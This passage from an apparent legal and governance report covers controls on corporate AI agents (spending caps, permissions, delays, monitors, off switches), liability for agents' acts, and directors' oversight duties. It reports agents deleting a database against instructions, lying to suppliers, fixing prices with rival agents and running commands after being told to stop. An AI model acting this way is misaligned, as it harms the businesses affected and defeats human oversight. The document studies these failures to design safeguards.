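A spending limit has to apply to the total, because a $1,000 cap on each order doesn't stop an agent from placing 10,000 orders of $20. The limit also has to cover all copies of an agent together, since three copies with separate $1,000 limits can spend $3,000. Orders have to count from the moment the agent sends them, as the EU rules require. Knight had position limits for some trading groups, but they didn't count outstanding orders. A company that counts only paid invoices also misses outstanding orders, since a supplier may not send the invoice for a month.

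A limit should also measure something that the agent is unlikely to have misunderstood. Suppose the pump maker needs 4,000 seals, which come in boxes of ten at $20 a box. An agent that mistakes boxes for single seals will order 4,000 boxes. A cap of 5,000 seals won't stop the order if the company's software relies on the agent's count of 4,000. A $10,000 budget would stop it, because the order costs $80,000 instead of $8,000.

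Someone other than the agent's user should control the limit. ESMA expects a firm's risk and compliance staff to take part in any change to a hard block. At the pump maker, the finance department might set the purchasing agent's budget, and the purchasing manager could not raise it alone. Directors may also have to make sure that such controls exist.

Spending limits don't prevent harmful actions that involve no spending, such as the command that deleted PocketOS's database or the lies that agents told suppliers in Vending-Bench. Permissions, which determine what an agent can do at all, can prevent some of these actions. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, however quickly it works or badly it misunderstands its task.

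Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have restricted its token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that customers could limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, such as the test system. He conceded that Railway had not made this option obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

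Abdelwahab and Crane both have a stake in the argument, and both may be partly right. Most of the restrictions Abdelwahab lists control where a token works, whereas Crane also wanted to control what it can do. A token for managing the live system's web addresses needs access to that system, so restricting it to one project might still have left the database exposed. A token that could change only web addresses would have protected the database. Abdelwahab says Railway does offer more detailed permissions for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

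Narrow permissions require someone to work out in advance what the agent will need. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more, and busy staff may give it broad access to avoid the interruptions. Permissions also can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs. For example, a purchasing agent has to be able to email suppliers, and it can use the same email account to lie to them.

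### Delaying and undoing actions

Another approach is to let the agent act quickly but delay when its actions become final. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the programming interface that the agent used did not. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since added the delay to the interface and now also delays deletion of the backups. PocketOS would now have 48 hours to notice the same command and recover.

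The pump maker could do something similar by holding the night's orders in a queue. At eight in the morning, the manager would check the totals for each supplier and part before releasing the orders. She would lose some of the benefit of an agent that works all night, since a few quotes might expire. But the agent would still have done the searching and comparing, and any mistakes would not yet have left the company's computers.

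Cancelling an order after it has gone out affects the other party. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled only trades at prices more than 60 percent away from a reference price, and traders complained that the process was not transparent. The regulators found that uncertainty about cancellations can make firms less willing to trade. A foundry that has started cutting metal will want payment if the pump maker cancels. The pump maker can negotiate a 24-hour right to cancel before it places the order, but suppliers may charge for it.

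Some actions cannot be undone. A competitor that has read a confidential email will remember it, and money sent to a fraudster is often gone within hours. A company has to prevent such actions by limiting the agent's permissions or requiring approval before it acts. Backups help with deletions only if the agent can't delete them too, so at least one copy should be stored where the agent's access tokens don't work.

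### Automatic monitors

Software can monitor an agent as fast as the agent acts. EU rules require trading firms to have monitoring systems that alert them within five seconds of a problem. But the alert has limited value if a person then has to act on it. If an agent is losing $1,000 a minute, the company loses $30,000 in the half hour it takes a manager to wake up, log in and understand the problem.

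A company can instead let the monitor stop the agent itself, but then every false alarm stops the agent needlessly. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and ten of them are wrong. A monitor that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good actions, raises about 109 alarms a day. Only about 8 percent of those alarms are real, and the other 100 or so would each stop the agent when it had done nothing wrong.

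If the agent suddenly makes 50 wrong orders a minute, the same monitor raises 45 alarms a minute, compared with about one every 13 minutes on a normal day. A rule that stops the agent after five alarms in a minute would almost never be triggered by accident, and in a real emergency it would act within seconds. ESMA similarly says that repeated soft blocks should alert monitoring staff. The five-alarm rule would not have saved PocketOS, where a single action did the damage.

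The monitor should also be independent of the agent. Under EU rules, the trader and a risk function that does not report to the trader must both monitor the algorithm. A copy of the same AI model can catch broken rules, as Vaid's reviewer did, but it may share the agent's mistakes. For simple mistakes, a few lines of ordinary code may work better. Knight needed only a program that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders that had come in.

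### Stopping an agent that has contracts running

A stop switch prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. The EU's "kill functionality" cancels unexecuted orders, while completed trades stand. When Knight's router stopped, Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions.

If the pump maker stops its agent at three in the morning, nine hours into the night, the company has already placed 162 orders. Some suppliers may have accepted and started packing. Stopping can also cause new problems, because the agent may have ordered pump housings in Mexico but not the bolts that fit them, or promised a German supplier an answer by six. The European Commission therefore requires trading firms to have plans for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and for managing the orders and positions it leaves behind. Firms must test these plans every year.

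A company that uses AI agents needs a current list of their open commitments, stored where people can read it after an agent has stopped. The list should show which agent made each commitment, as EU rules require for trading orders. After a shutdown, someone has to decide which commitments to keep, cancel or finish by hand. Without the list, a manager may hesitate to stop an agent because she can't tell what that will interrupt.

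The person who can stop an agent also needs to know when to do so. Knight Capital had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers kept looking for the cause while the router kept trading. A written rule could require staff to stop the system once losses pass a set amount and investigate afterwards. Stopping an agent for an hour by mistake usually does far less harm than letting a fault run for an hour, though this may not hold for an agent that manages a hospital's supply orders or a power plant's fuel purchases.

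The off switch should work without the agent's cooperation. Crane describes a case in which a user told Cursor's agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. Cancelling an agent's access tokens and payment cards is more reliable than sending it a message, and also stops every copy of the agent that uses them. ESMA expects trading firms that rent algorithms from a supplier to be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. A company that rents an AI agent needs the same power, because the supplier may be unreachable when the agent has to be stopped.

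## Who is liable for what a company's AI agent does

If someone at the pump maker stops its purchasing agent at three in the morning, the company still has 162 orders to pay for or cancel. The agent owns nothing and nobody can sue it, so unless the orders count as the company's own, the suppliers have nobody to claim from.

Attribution is the legal rule by which an act, or the knowledge or intent behind it, counts as a company's own. A company can only act through others, so courts have long had ways to attribute people's acts to it. These work fairly well for an AI agent's purchases, less well for injuries, and much less well for fraud, where a claim depends on what somebody knew.

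### How a company answers for the people who work for it

The simplest basis for holding a company liable is authority that it actually gave. If a purchasing manager may sign orders up to $50,000, an order for $40,000 binds her employer. The limits of her authority depend partly on what she could reasonably believe her employer wanted, so an instruction to "buy as cheaply as possible" doesn't authorize her to buy stolen parts. An AI agent has both instructions and permissions, and these can conflict. The agent at PocketOS was instructed not to delete anything unasked, but it had a token that allowed it to delete everything. It is unclear whether a court should treat the instructions or the permissions as the agent's authority.

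A company can also owe money on a deal it never authorised, if it led the other side to believe that its legal agent had authority. When the manager signs for $60,000, the supplier can usually hold the company to the order, because the company gave her the job and the supplier couldn't see her limit. This doctrine, called apparent authority, applies quite well to an AI agent that uses the company's email address and payment account. It applies less well when the supplier uses an AI agent too, because nobody at the supplier had any belief about the buying agent's authority when the deal was made.

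Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully they chose and supervised them. Suppose a support clerk carelessly tells a customer that he can open a running pump, and the customer loses a finger. The customer has to prove only that the clerk was careless. If an AI agent gives the same advice, the employer has no employee's wrong to answer for, because software has no legal duty to take care.

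The customer would then have to show that the company itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent. Courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. If a check costs $200 a year and would remove a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $50,000 injury, it prevents only $50 of harm a year on average. A company that skips it may not be careless, and the customer may get nothing. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care can't remove the risk. The main alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe strict liability for companies that deploy agents as an open legal question.

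A company can be liable even if its agent causes harm in an unpredictable way. Blycha and colleagues point out that a defendant only has to be able to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. There are already published cases of agents taking drastic actions without permission, so a company would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen another. Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may even treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate.

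### Contracts that no person has read

Companies were using computers to reorder stock long before AI agents existed, so contract law has had time to adapt. The 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is law in every US state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Its central rule on automation is section 14. The Massachusetts version lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*).

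UETA's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool and thought the intention to make a contract came from the company's decision to program and use it. They also foresaw programs that learn from experience, and left courts to adapt the definition. Section 14 settles only that a contract can exist. Ordinary contract law still determines its terms and whether a mistake undoes it. UETA gives a special right to cancel to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's program, if the program offered no chance to correct it, but not to a company whose own program made the error.

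The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law and its guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated action. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected result doesn't prevent attribution.

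Attribution is not the same as liability, though. Under article 8, which countries can leave out, the other party may not rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

1. The company whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

Suppose the pump maker's sales agent sells 500 pumps to a distributor's buying agent for $4 each, when the list price is $400. The agents finish in 30 milliseconds, and nobody at either company sees the deal until morning. The pump maker would receive $2,000 for pumps listed at $200,000.

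Under UETA the two agents have probably made a contract, so the pump maker has to rely on the law of mistake. US courts are most willing to release a company from its own mistake if the other side had reason to know of it. The pump maker will argue that anyone in the trade would have recognized the mistake from the price, and the distributor will reply that no person was watching the transaction.

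Article 8 would help the pump maker only if its conditions were met. The first might fail if the company's agent had made similar sales before, because a court could decide that the company should have expected another. The second is harder to apply. Under UNCITRAL's guide, the test is what a reasonable person in the distributor's situation would have known. Someone reading the offer would see that $4 was a mistake, but if the reasonable person is someone running software that compares thousands of prices a minute, the answer may depend on whether the distributor should have programmed its agent to reject implausibly low prices.

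Neither rule does much to protect a company from ordinary bad deals. At $340 a pump, the distributor would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the pump maker would be $30,000 short. The pump maker would also probably have to pay for 4,000 boxes of seals, because a supplier can't tell from an order how many seals a customer needs. Speed also makes mistakes harder to undo. By morning the distributor's agent may have resold 300 of the $4 pumps to builders, who have done nothing wrong and want their deliveries.

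Companies can avoid much of this by agreeing on terms in advance, for example that a sale more than 20 percent below list price doesn't bind them until a person confirms it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms with UNCITRAL (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026), though the European Law Institute had not approved their May draft. For contracts without such terms, Cheong and Zou propose adapting unconscionability, a doctrine that lets courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair bargains.

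### False statements and the "autonomous AI" defence

Most rulings so far concern software that gave someone false information. The best known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that customers could travel first and claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. But the message linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline refused a refund.

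Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal considered the chatbot just part of the website and thought customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

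Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving inaccurate information to someone who reasonably relies on it. The tribunal treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own, so it didn't have to find that an employee had been careless. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but it didn't say what testing would have been enough. If other courts reason the same way, companies may find it hard to defend any false answer their chatbots give. But the decision is weak authority because it comes from a small-claims tribunal, and because Air Canada offered little evidence and never produced the contract terms it relied on.

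A Munich court later took a similar approach, holding Google directly liable on 9 June 2026 for AI search summaries that tied two publishers to scams (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). None of the sources the summaries cited made that connection. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check for themselves. The court disagreed and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that regulators and insurers are also making businesses bear the cost of invented answers. The two court cases were fairly easy, though, because a company plainly publishes what appears on its own website. Neither involved software that signed a contract or moved money.

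California has ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for California's senators, found no case in which the defence had succeeded and gave one example of an attempt, *Moffatt*. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet worried that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, and a late amendment clarified which arguments defendants can still make.

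AB 316 removes a defense but doesn't make anyone liable. The customer who lost a finger would still have to prove that the pump maker was careless. Courts will also have to separate the forbidden argument that "the agent acted on its own" from the permitted argument that "nobody could have foreseen what the agent did", even though both can describe the same event.

### Defective software in the European Union

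A person injured by software may have an easier claim in the EU. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, software is a product, and its manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defect even if the manufacturer took care. The directive's recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, treat companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. The directive covers products that enter the market or come into service after 8 December 2026.

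A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The claimant normally has to prove the defect and that it caused the damage. But if the technology makes this excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link unless the defendant proves otherwise. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, but not by blaming a software update that it controlled.

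Suppose an AI agent that runs home heating switches it off during a frost, and the pipes burst. Under the directive, a family could claim from the agent's developer without explaining what went wrong inside the model. A factory with the same damage could not, because the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes property used solely for business. It also does not cover purely financial losses, such as the unwanted seals.

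A company that only rents an agent is usually not its manufacturer, but it can become one by putting its own name on the agent, or by substantially modifying it and then putting it into service. The directive therefore mainly affects developers, and national law still decides when the company using the agent is liable.

### The FTC chairman and "rogue" agents

The White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sees less of a problem. In September 2026 he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports. According to Ferguson, when companies claimed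 that a system had escaped human control, the audit trails showed it doing what people had told it to.

PocketOS is a counterexample, since its agent broke a written instruction. Brinsa replies that the agent used only the access people had given it. This is a good reason to hold some company responsible, but it doesn't establish which one.

Ferguson's remarks are not law, and his record suggests he wouldn't blame developers for everything. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He thought a supplier should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the tool illegally. The FTC has since begun an industry-wide investigation of leading AI developers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

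Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that consumer protection law applies to autonomous agents but that criminal hacking laws may not. A bipartisan group of senators wants makers and users of advanced models to face both civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. California has already sued the developer OpenAI. In the suit, filed on 16 November 2026, the state alleges that the company tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety, according to Blycha and colleagues.

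### What a company knew and intended

Suppose the pump maker's agent lies to a supplier about the prices the company pays other suppliers, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vending-Bench, while the purchasing manager is asleep. The supplier may have a claim for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did. Fraud is harder to prove, because it generally requires someone who knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Courts usually look for that knowledge in a company's employees, and in this case no employee knew about the statement.

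If the law counted only what employees know, a company that never opened its agents' logs would be less exposed to liability than one that checked them. But counting every line of the logs would go too far the other way, because a company would then "know" about a supplier's bankruptcy even if an agent had only opened an email about it and ignored it. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes work by Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, who warn that the reasoning logs of a company run by AI could run to millions or billions of documents.

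One way to determine a company's intent is to look at how people designed and deployed its agent. If the distributor had set its agent to hunt for other companies' pricing errors, that setting would be good evidence. UNCITRAL considered a rule like this but left the matter to judges, partly because existing legal requirements vary widely. This approach works less well when the instruction is innocent, such as "buy cheaply", and the agent comes up with the lie itself.

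Courts could instead examine what information the agent had when it acted, as Andon Labs does to tell lies from honest mistakes. They wouldn't have to decide whether software has a mind. But they would need logs that people can read, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that are harder to follow. Hoel and Aguirre propose banning unreadable reasoning and making developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability.

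A third approach is to ask what the company ought to have known, as article 8 does for contracts. This seems adequate when a supplier only wants its money back. Punishing a company for fraud on that basis is a bigger step, because the punishment is normally for deliberate dishonesty. Delaware's draft bill on AI-managed companies instead relies on presumptions of knowledge and intent.

### Dividing one loss

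Several companies may contribute to the same failure. Suppose a software company's coding agent deletes a car-rental firm's bookings, much as happened at PocketOS, and the rental firm loses $100,000. The software company is the deployer, and its cloud provider is the tool supplier. The fault shares below are invented, but the precautions come from the PocketOS case.

| Company | What it could have done | Share of fault | Pays by fault | Pays under the contracts |
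|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deployer | Kept the powerful token away from the agent and stored a separate backup | 50% | $50,000 | $98,200 |
| Tool supplier | Delayed deletions and made narrow tokens the easy choice | 30% | $30,000 | $1,200 |
| Model developer | Trained the model to obey the rule against destructive commands | 20% | $20,000 | $600 |

The last column assumes that the rental firm has a contract only with the deployer and recovers its whole loss from it. The deployer can then claim against its own suppliers, but their terms cap their liability at a year's fees, which are $1,200 and $600. The rental firm might do no better by suing those suppliers directly, because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss between companies that have no contract with each other. If the deployer cannot pay, the rental firm bears much of the loss itself.

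The deployer should arguably pay most, because it chose where the agent worked and what it could reach. But the tool supplier could have protected all its customers with one change, and a $1,200 bill gives it little reason to do so. Railway added a delay after the PocketOS deletion, but by then Crane had complained in public.

By contrast, a consumer injured by defective software in the EU could claim the full amount from any manufacturer liable for the defect, including the maker of a faulty component. No contract between the companies could reduce the consumer's claim. The company that paid could then try to recover part of the money from the others. A small software firm may be exempt from such recovery if the manufacturer that built the firm's component into a product had agreed to waive its right to recover from the firm.

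Dividing liability by fault also depends on records that show which company's instruction or permission led to the damage. Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to connect to a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They want a register that ties each agent to an identified person or company. Until something like it exists, a deployer's best protection is to keep its own logs and negotiate higher liability caps with its suppliers, although a small company may have to accept whatever terms they offer.

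## What directors must do when AI agents act for the company

When a company pays for what its AI agent did, its shareholders bear the loss. They may sue the directors on the company's behalf for letting it happen, and any damages go to the company.

Directors can't review an agent's decisions one at a time. Suppose the Ohio pump maker sells 20,000 spare parts online, and a pricing agent changes each price about 100 times a day. The agent would make about 2 million decisions a day, or roughly 180 million between quarterly board meetings. Even if each meeting lasted six hours and covered nothing else, the board would have to approve about 8,400 prices a second.

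Courts mostly ask whether directors had a way to hear about serious problems and what they did once they heard. They don't expect directors to check every action an AI agent takes, just as they never expected them to read every invoice.

### Care, loyalty and oversight in Delaware

Many large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so its courts have produced the most detailed rulings on directors' duties. Directors there owe the company a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company's benefit. If they are informed, honest and free of conflicts, the "business judgment rule" protects their decision even if it turns out badly. Directors who study the evidence on pricing agents before adopting one are therefore unlikely to be held liable if the agent merely loses money.

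Directors rarely pay damages for carelessness. A breach of the duty of care requires gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness. Companies can also adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for such a breach. These clauses don't cover disloyalty, as The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) points out, so shareholders usually try to prove disloyalty instead.

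Poor oversight counts as disloyalty only if the directors acted in bad faith. Under a 1996 ruling known as *Caremark*, shareholders can show bad faith by proving that the directors either made no real effort to set up a system for reporting problems, or had a system and consciously ignored its reports.

The best-known example of a missing system is Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. The company had received ten positive listeria tests in 2014, and according to the shareholder's complaint, managers knew about them but the board did not. The board's minutes for that year mention a good report from a Texas environmental regulator and a sanitation audit that "went well". In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) allowed the case against the directors to proceed. Blue Bell had followed some food safety rules, and its managers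 regularly discussed operations with the board, but neither fact showed that the directors themselves had tried to monitor the company's most important legal risk.

Officers have a similar duty within their own areas. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, Laster (2023) let shareholders sue the company's former head of human resources for ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. An officer must deal with such signs or report them upward, and can't ignore credible evidence of lawbreaking because it concerns another department. Goodwin (2023) reports that the court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors. An AI agent that does an officer's job doesn't owe this duty, so the company needs a person who owes it.

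### When a warning counts as a red flag

In August 2026, Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed a *Caremark* claim against Boeing's directors and officers in a Delaware Courts ruling. A panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024 because workers had not replaced four bolts. The shareholders listed 95 pages of warnings that the board had received over three years. Zurn agreed with the defendants that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and found that most of the warnings were routine reports.

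The ruling sets a high bar for what counts as a red flag. Boeing's board received a report that the problem of workers wrongly certifying production steps had stayed "steady" for three years, and that the company's remedies had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn did not treat this as a red flag, because managers were still working on the problem. A warning must also concern misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. If a board hears that its purchasing agent lied to suppliers, a court might not treat this as a warning that its pricing agent would form a cartel, although shareholders could argue that both show a failure to control agents.

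Delaware courts also separate legal risk from business risk. Zurn quotes a 2022 decision which found that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. Shareholders therefore have almost no oversight claim if the pump maker's agent buys 4,000 boxes of seals by mistake, however large the waste, but they have a better one if the agent breaks the law.

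This approach has a practical advantage, because directors would have a reason to ask for fewer detailed reports if those reports could easily become evidence of bad faith. Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, stress that Boeing's extensive records helped its directors win. Their law firm represented the defendants, but the court's opinion supports this point.

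Some claims survive an early motion to dismiss. One is the 2025 case against former directors and officers of the drug company Teligent, described in Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. Another, from January 2026, involves sexual misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026). The Blue Bell case finally went to trial in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would very probably win, though their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the court.

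As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about AI (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, 2026). The law professor Pierluigi Matera expects the legal standard to stay the same. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that directors can't consciously disregard a warning their software never raised, but that ignoring signs that the software itself is failing can count as conscious disregard. Such signs may include a sudden fall in the number of alerts or a regulator's inquiry into something the software reports as normal.

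### Stricter duties in Britain and South Africa

The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence. They must take at least as much care as a reasonably diligent person in the same job would. Directors with special expertise must meet a higher standard, so a former software engineer on the pump maker's board would have to ask better questions about the company's AI agents than a colleague from sales.

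Directors can breach this duty through ordinary carelessness, and the Act voids any clause that excuses them from liability to the company for negligence. They can delegate a task, but they still have to supervise how it is done. An English court explained this when it disqualified three former directors of Barings Bank, which the trader Nick Leeson brought down in 1995. Barings' managers had relied on reports of remarkable profits from a business they did not understand, and directors could easily make the same mistake with a successful AI agent.

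A director who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation is not exercising independent judgment. In *The rise of AI board members*, Bana and Julka (2026) write that most legal systems let AI advise a board but not take over its core authority. They add that directors must oversee how the company selects, tests and uses an AI system and be able to challenge what it produces, though they don't need to be able to explain everything it does before they use it.

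*AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026) reports that King V, South Africa's corporate governance code, calls for clear accountability, human oversight and ways to override AI that adequately protect the organisation and its stakeholders. For an agent that sets 2 million prices a day, an adequate override may have to include an automatic stop.

Davison also cites an article from the University of Fort Hare, which argues that South African directors can delegate their duties only to a person or a legal entity, and an AI system is neither. The forensics consultant Elani Vogel suggests having a human expert validate the AI's output before it reaches the board. An expert could do this for a report on a proposed merger, but couldn't check 2 million prices a day and would have to test the system and sample its decisions instead.

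### What the board has to keep for itself

A board can let an agent make individual decisions, but it has to decide what the agent is for, how far its authority goes and how the board will learn of trouble. At the pump maker, the division might look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Today's price for one seal | The agent |
| Price limits for each group of parts | An officer, within a policy the board has approved |
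| Whether an agent should set prices, and what it should aim for | The board |
| Which problems must reach the board, and how quickly | The board |

*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the decision to adopt AI as part of the board's responsibility for strategy. The goal an agent is given matters as much as the decision to adopt it. A board that approves "maximise profit" as a pricing agent's only goal is giving it, perhaps without realising, the kind of instruction under which agents in Vending-Bench lied and fixed prices.

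**Limits of authority.** Directors can ask managers to work out the details of an agent's limits, but nobody should let the agent change them. If a pricing agent could widen its own permitted price range, the board's policy would not reliably restrict the prices it set.

**Reporting.** Many companies already use software to decide which complaints and anomalies managers see. If the AI agent that sets prices also writes the board's pricing report, the directors depend on it for evidence of its own mistakes. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. An AI agent is not an officer, employee or human expert, though its dashboard may count as a company record. Matera thinks this protection requires directors to keep checking whether their reliance is still reasonable.

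Quarterly reports are also too slow to warn the board of a fault. A fault that starts at a random moment runs for about 45 days on average before the next meeting, long enough for the pricing agent to set 90 million prices. A board could instead require immediate reports of certain events, such as any message between the agent and a competitor. The company's lawyer might have to see the report the same day and tell the chair within 24 hours. The controls that stop the agent must work even faster, and the board must make sure that someone has built and tested them.

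### Six weeks of green lights

Suppose the pricing agent starts exchanging messages with competitors' agents and agrees on minimum prices, as agents did in Vending-Bench Arena. This continues for six weeks, during which it sets 84 million prices. The company's dashboard tracks profit margins, downtime and customer complaints, but nobody has thought to track contact with competitors. The dashboard therefore shows no problems, and the cartel even improves the margins.

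The company may owe damages to its customers whatever its directors knew. Whether anyone has to compensate the company depends on facts that the dashboard doesn't show. If the pump maker is a Delaware company, the likely results are:

| What the evidence shows | Who probably failed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The board received regular reports on competition law, and nobody saw a warning | Nobody, under the bad-faith test | An imperfect system is not bad faith (*Caremark*) |
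| The board never tried to get reports on whether prices were legal | The directors, if this was a central legal risk | They made no effort to monitor it (*Marchand*) |
| The chief sales officer read the messages in week two, understood them and did nothing | The officer | Officers must act on red flags or report them (*McDonald's*) |
| A regulator asked about the prices, and the directors knowingly relied on the green dashboard without investigating | Possibly the directors | They may have ignored a sign that the monitor was failing |
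| The directors knew about the cartel and kept it going for the profits | The directors | They knowingly broke the law for profit (*Massey*, a 2011 mining case) |

The outcome is hardest to predict when the board never asked for reports. Blue Bell made almost nothing but ice cream, so food safety was obviously central. A pump maker's directors could argue that their main legal risk was unsafe pumps. Shareholders would reply that competition law became central once the company let an agent that could write to competitors set every price. Matera's argument that AI can become critical to a company supports the shareholders, but no Delaware court had tested it by May 2026.

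A board that discussed competition law every quarter would probably be safe from liability in Delaware, even though a cartel among AI agents could begin and end between two meetings. In *Marchand*, Strine cited quarterly or twice-yearly discussions of food safety as examples of what Blue Bell's board lacked. Those intervals made sense for listeria, which built up in Blue Bell's factories over years.

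In Britain, the company could recover its losses from directors who were merely careless, so the board that asked for no reports would be more likely to be held liable there. A court would ask whether reasonable directors would have known that pricing agents might collude. Andon Labs has published several examples of such collusion, which makes ignorance harder to defend in late 2026 than it was two years earlier. The company would still have to show that better supervision would have prevented or reduced the loss.

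### Could an AI agent be a director?

Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, which rules out both AI agents and companies. The UK requires at least one director to be an individual, which allows a company to hold another seat, but an AI agent by itself is not a company. Delaware's draft bill on AI-managed companies would create a separate kind of entity.

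The legal scholar Zhaoyi Li proposes that AI agents serve as independent directors on ordinary boards, always as a minority. Heminway (2026), in *Bots as Corporate Directors*, reviews the proposal, which comes from Li's 2024 article *Artificial Fiduciaries*. Li describes the ideal role of these AI directors as somewhere between a human fiduciary and a tool. Lawmakers would have to drop the requirement that directors be natural persons. Li also suggests a minimum number of human directors, term limits for the AI directors, rules on their votes and a right for shareholders to sue them.

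Li mainly argues that human directors are often less independent than they look. For example, one director of Blue Bell had worked there since 1981 and owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him. The Delaware Supreme Court doubted that he could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive, whereas an AI director would not owe its career to anyone.

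Someone has to choose an AI director, write its instructions and decide whether to renew its contract. If the chief executive does this, the AI may be less independent than a stubborn human director. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes a chief executive who, half joking, asked a software company for an AI director at half the price of a human one, saying he wanted to make his directors nervous.

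Several other objections concern what happens after a bad decision:

- **An AI director has no assets.** Shareholders who won a lawsuit against it would collect nothing unless its developer or an insurer paid. Li builds on an earlier proposal by Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson for companies to hire outside providers of board services, and a provider of that kind could have money to lose.
- **It has no shame.** Human directors rarely pay damages themselves, so the fear of public disgrace may influence them more than the fear of a court judgment. The AI's developer has a reputation to protect, but a scandal at one small customer might hardly affect it.
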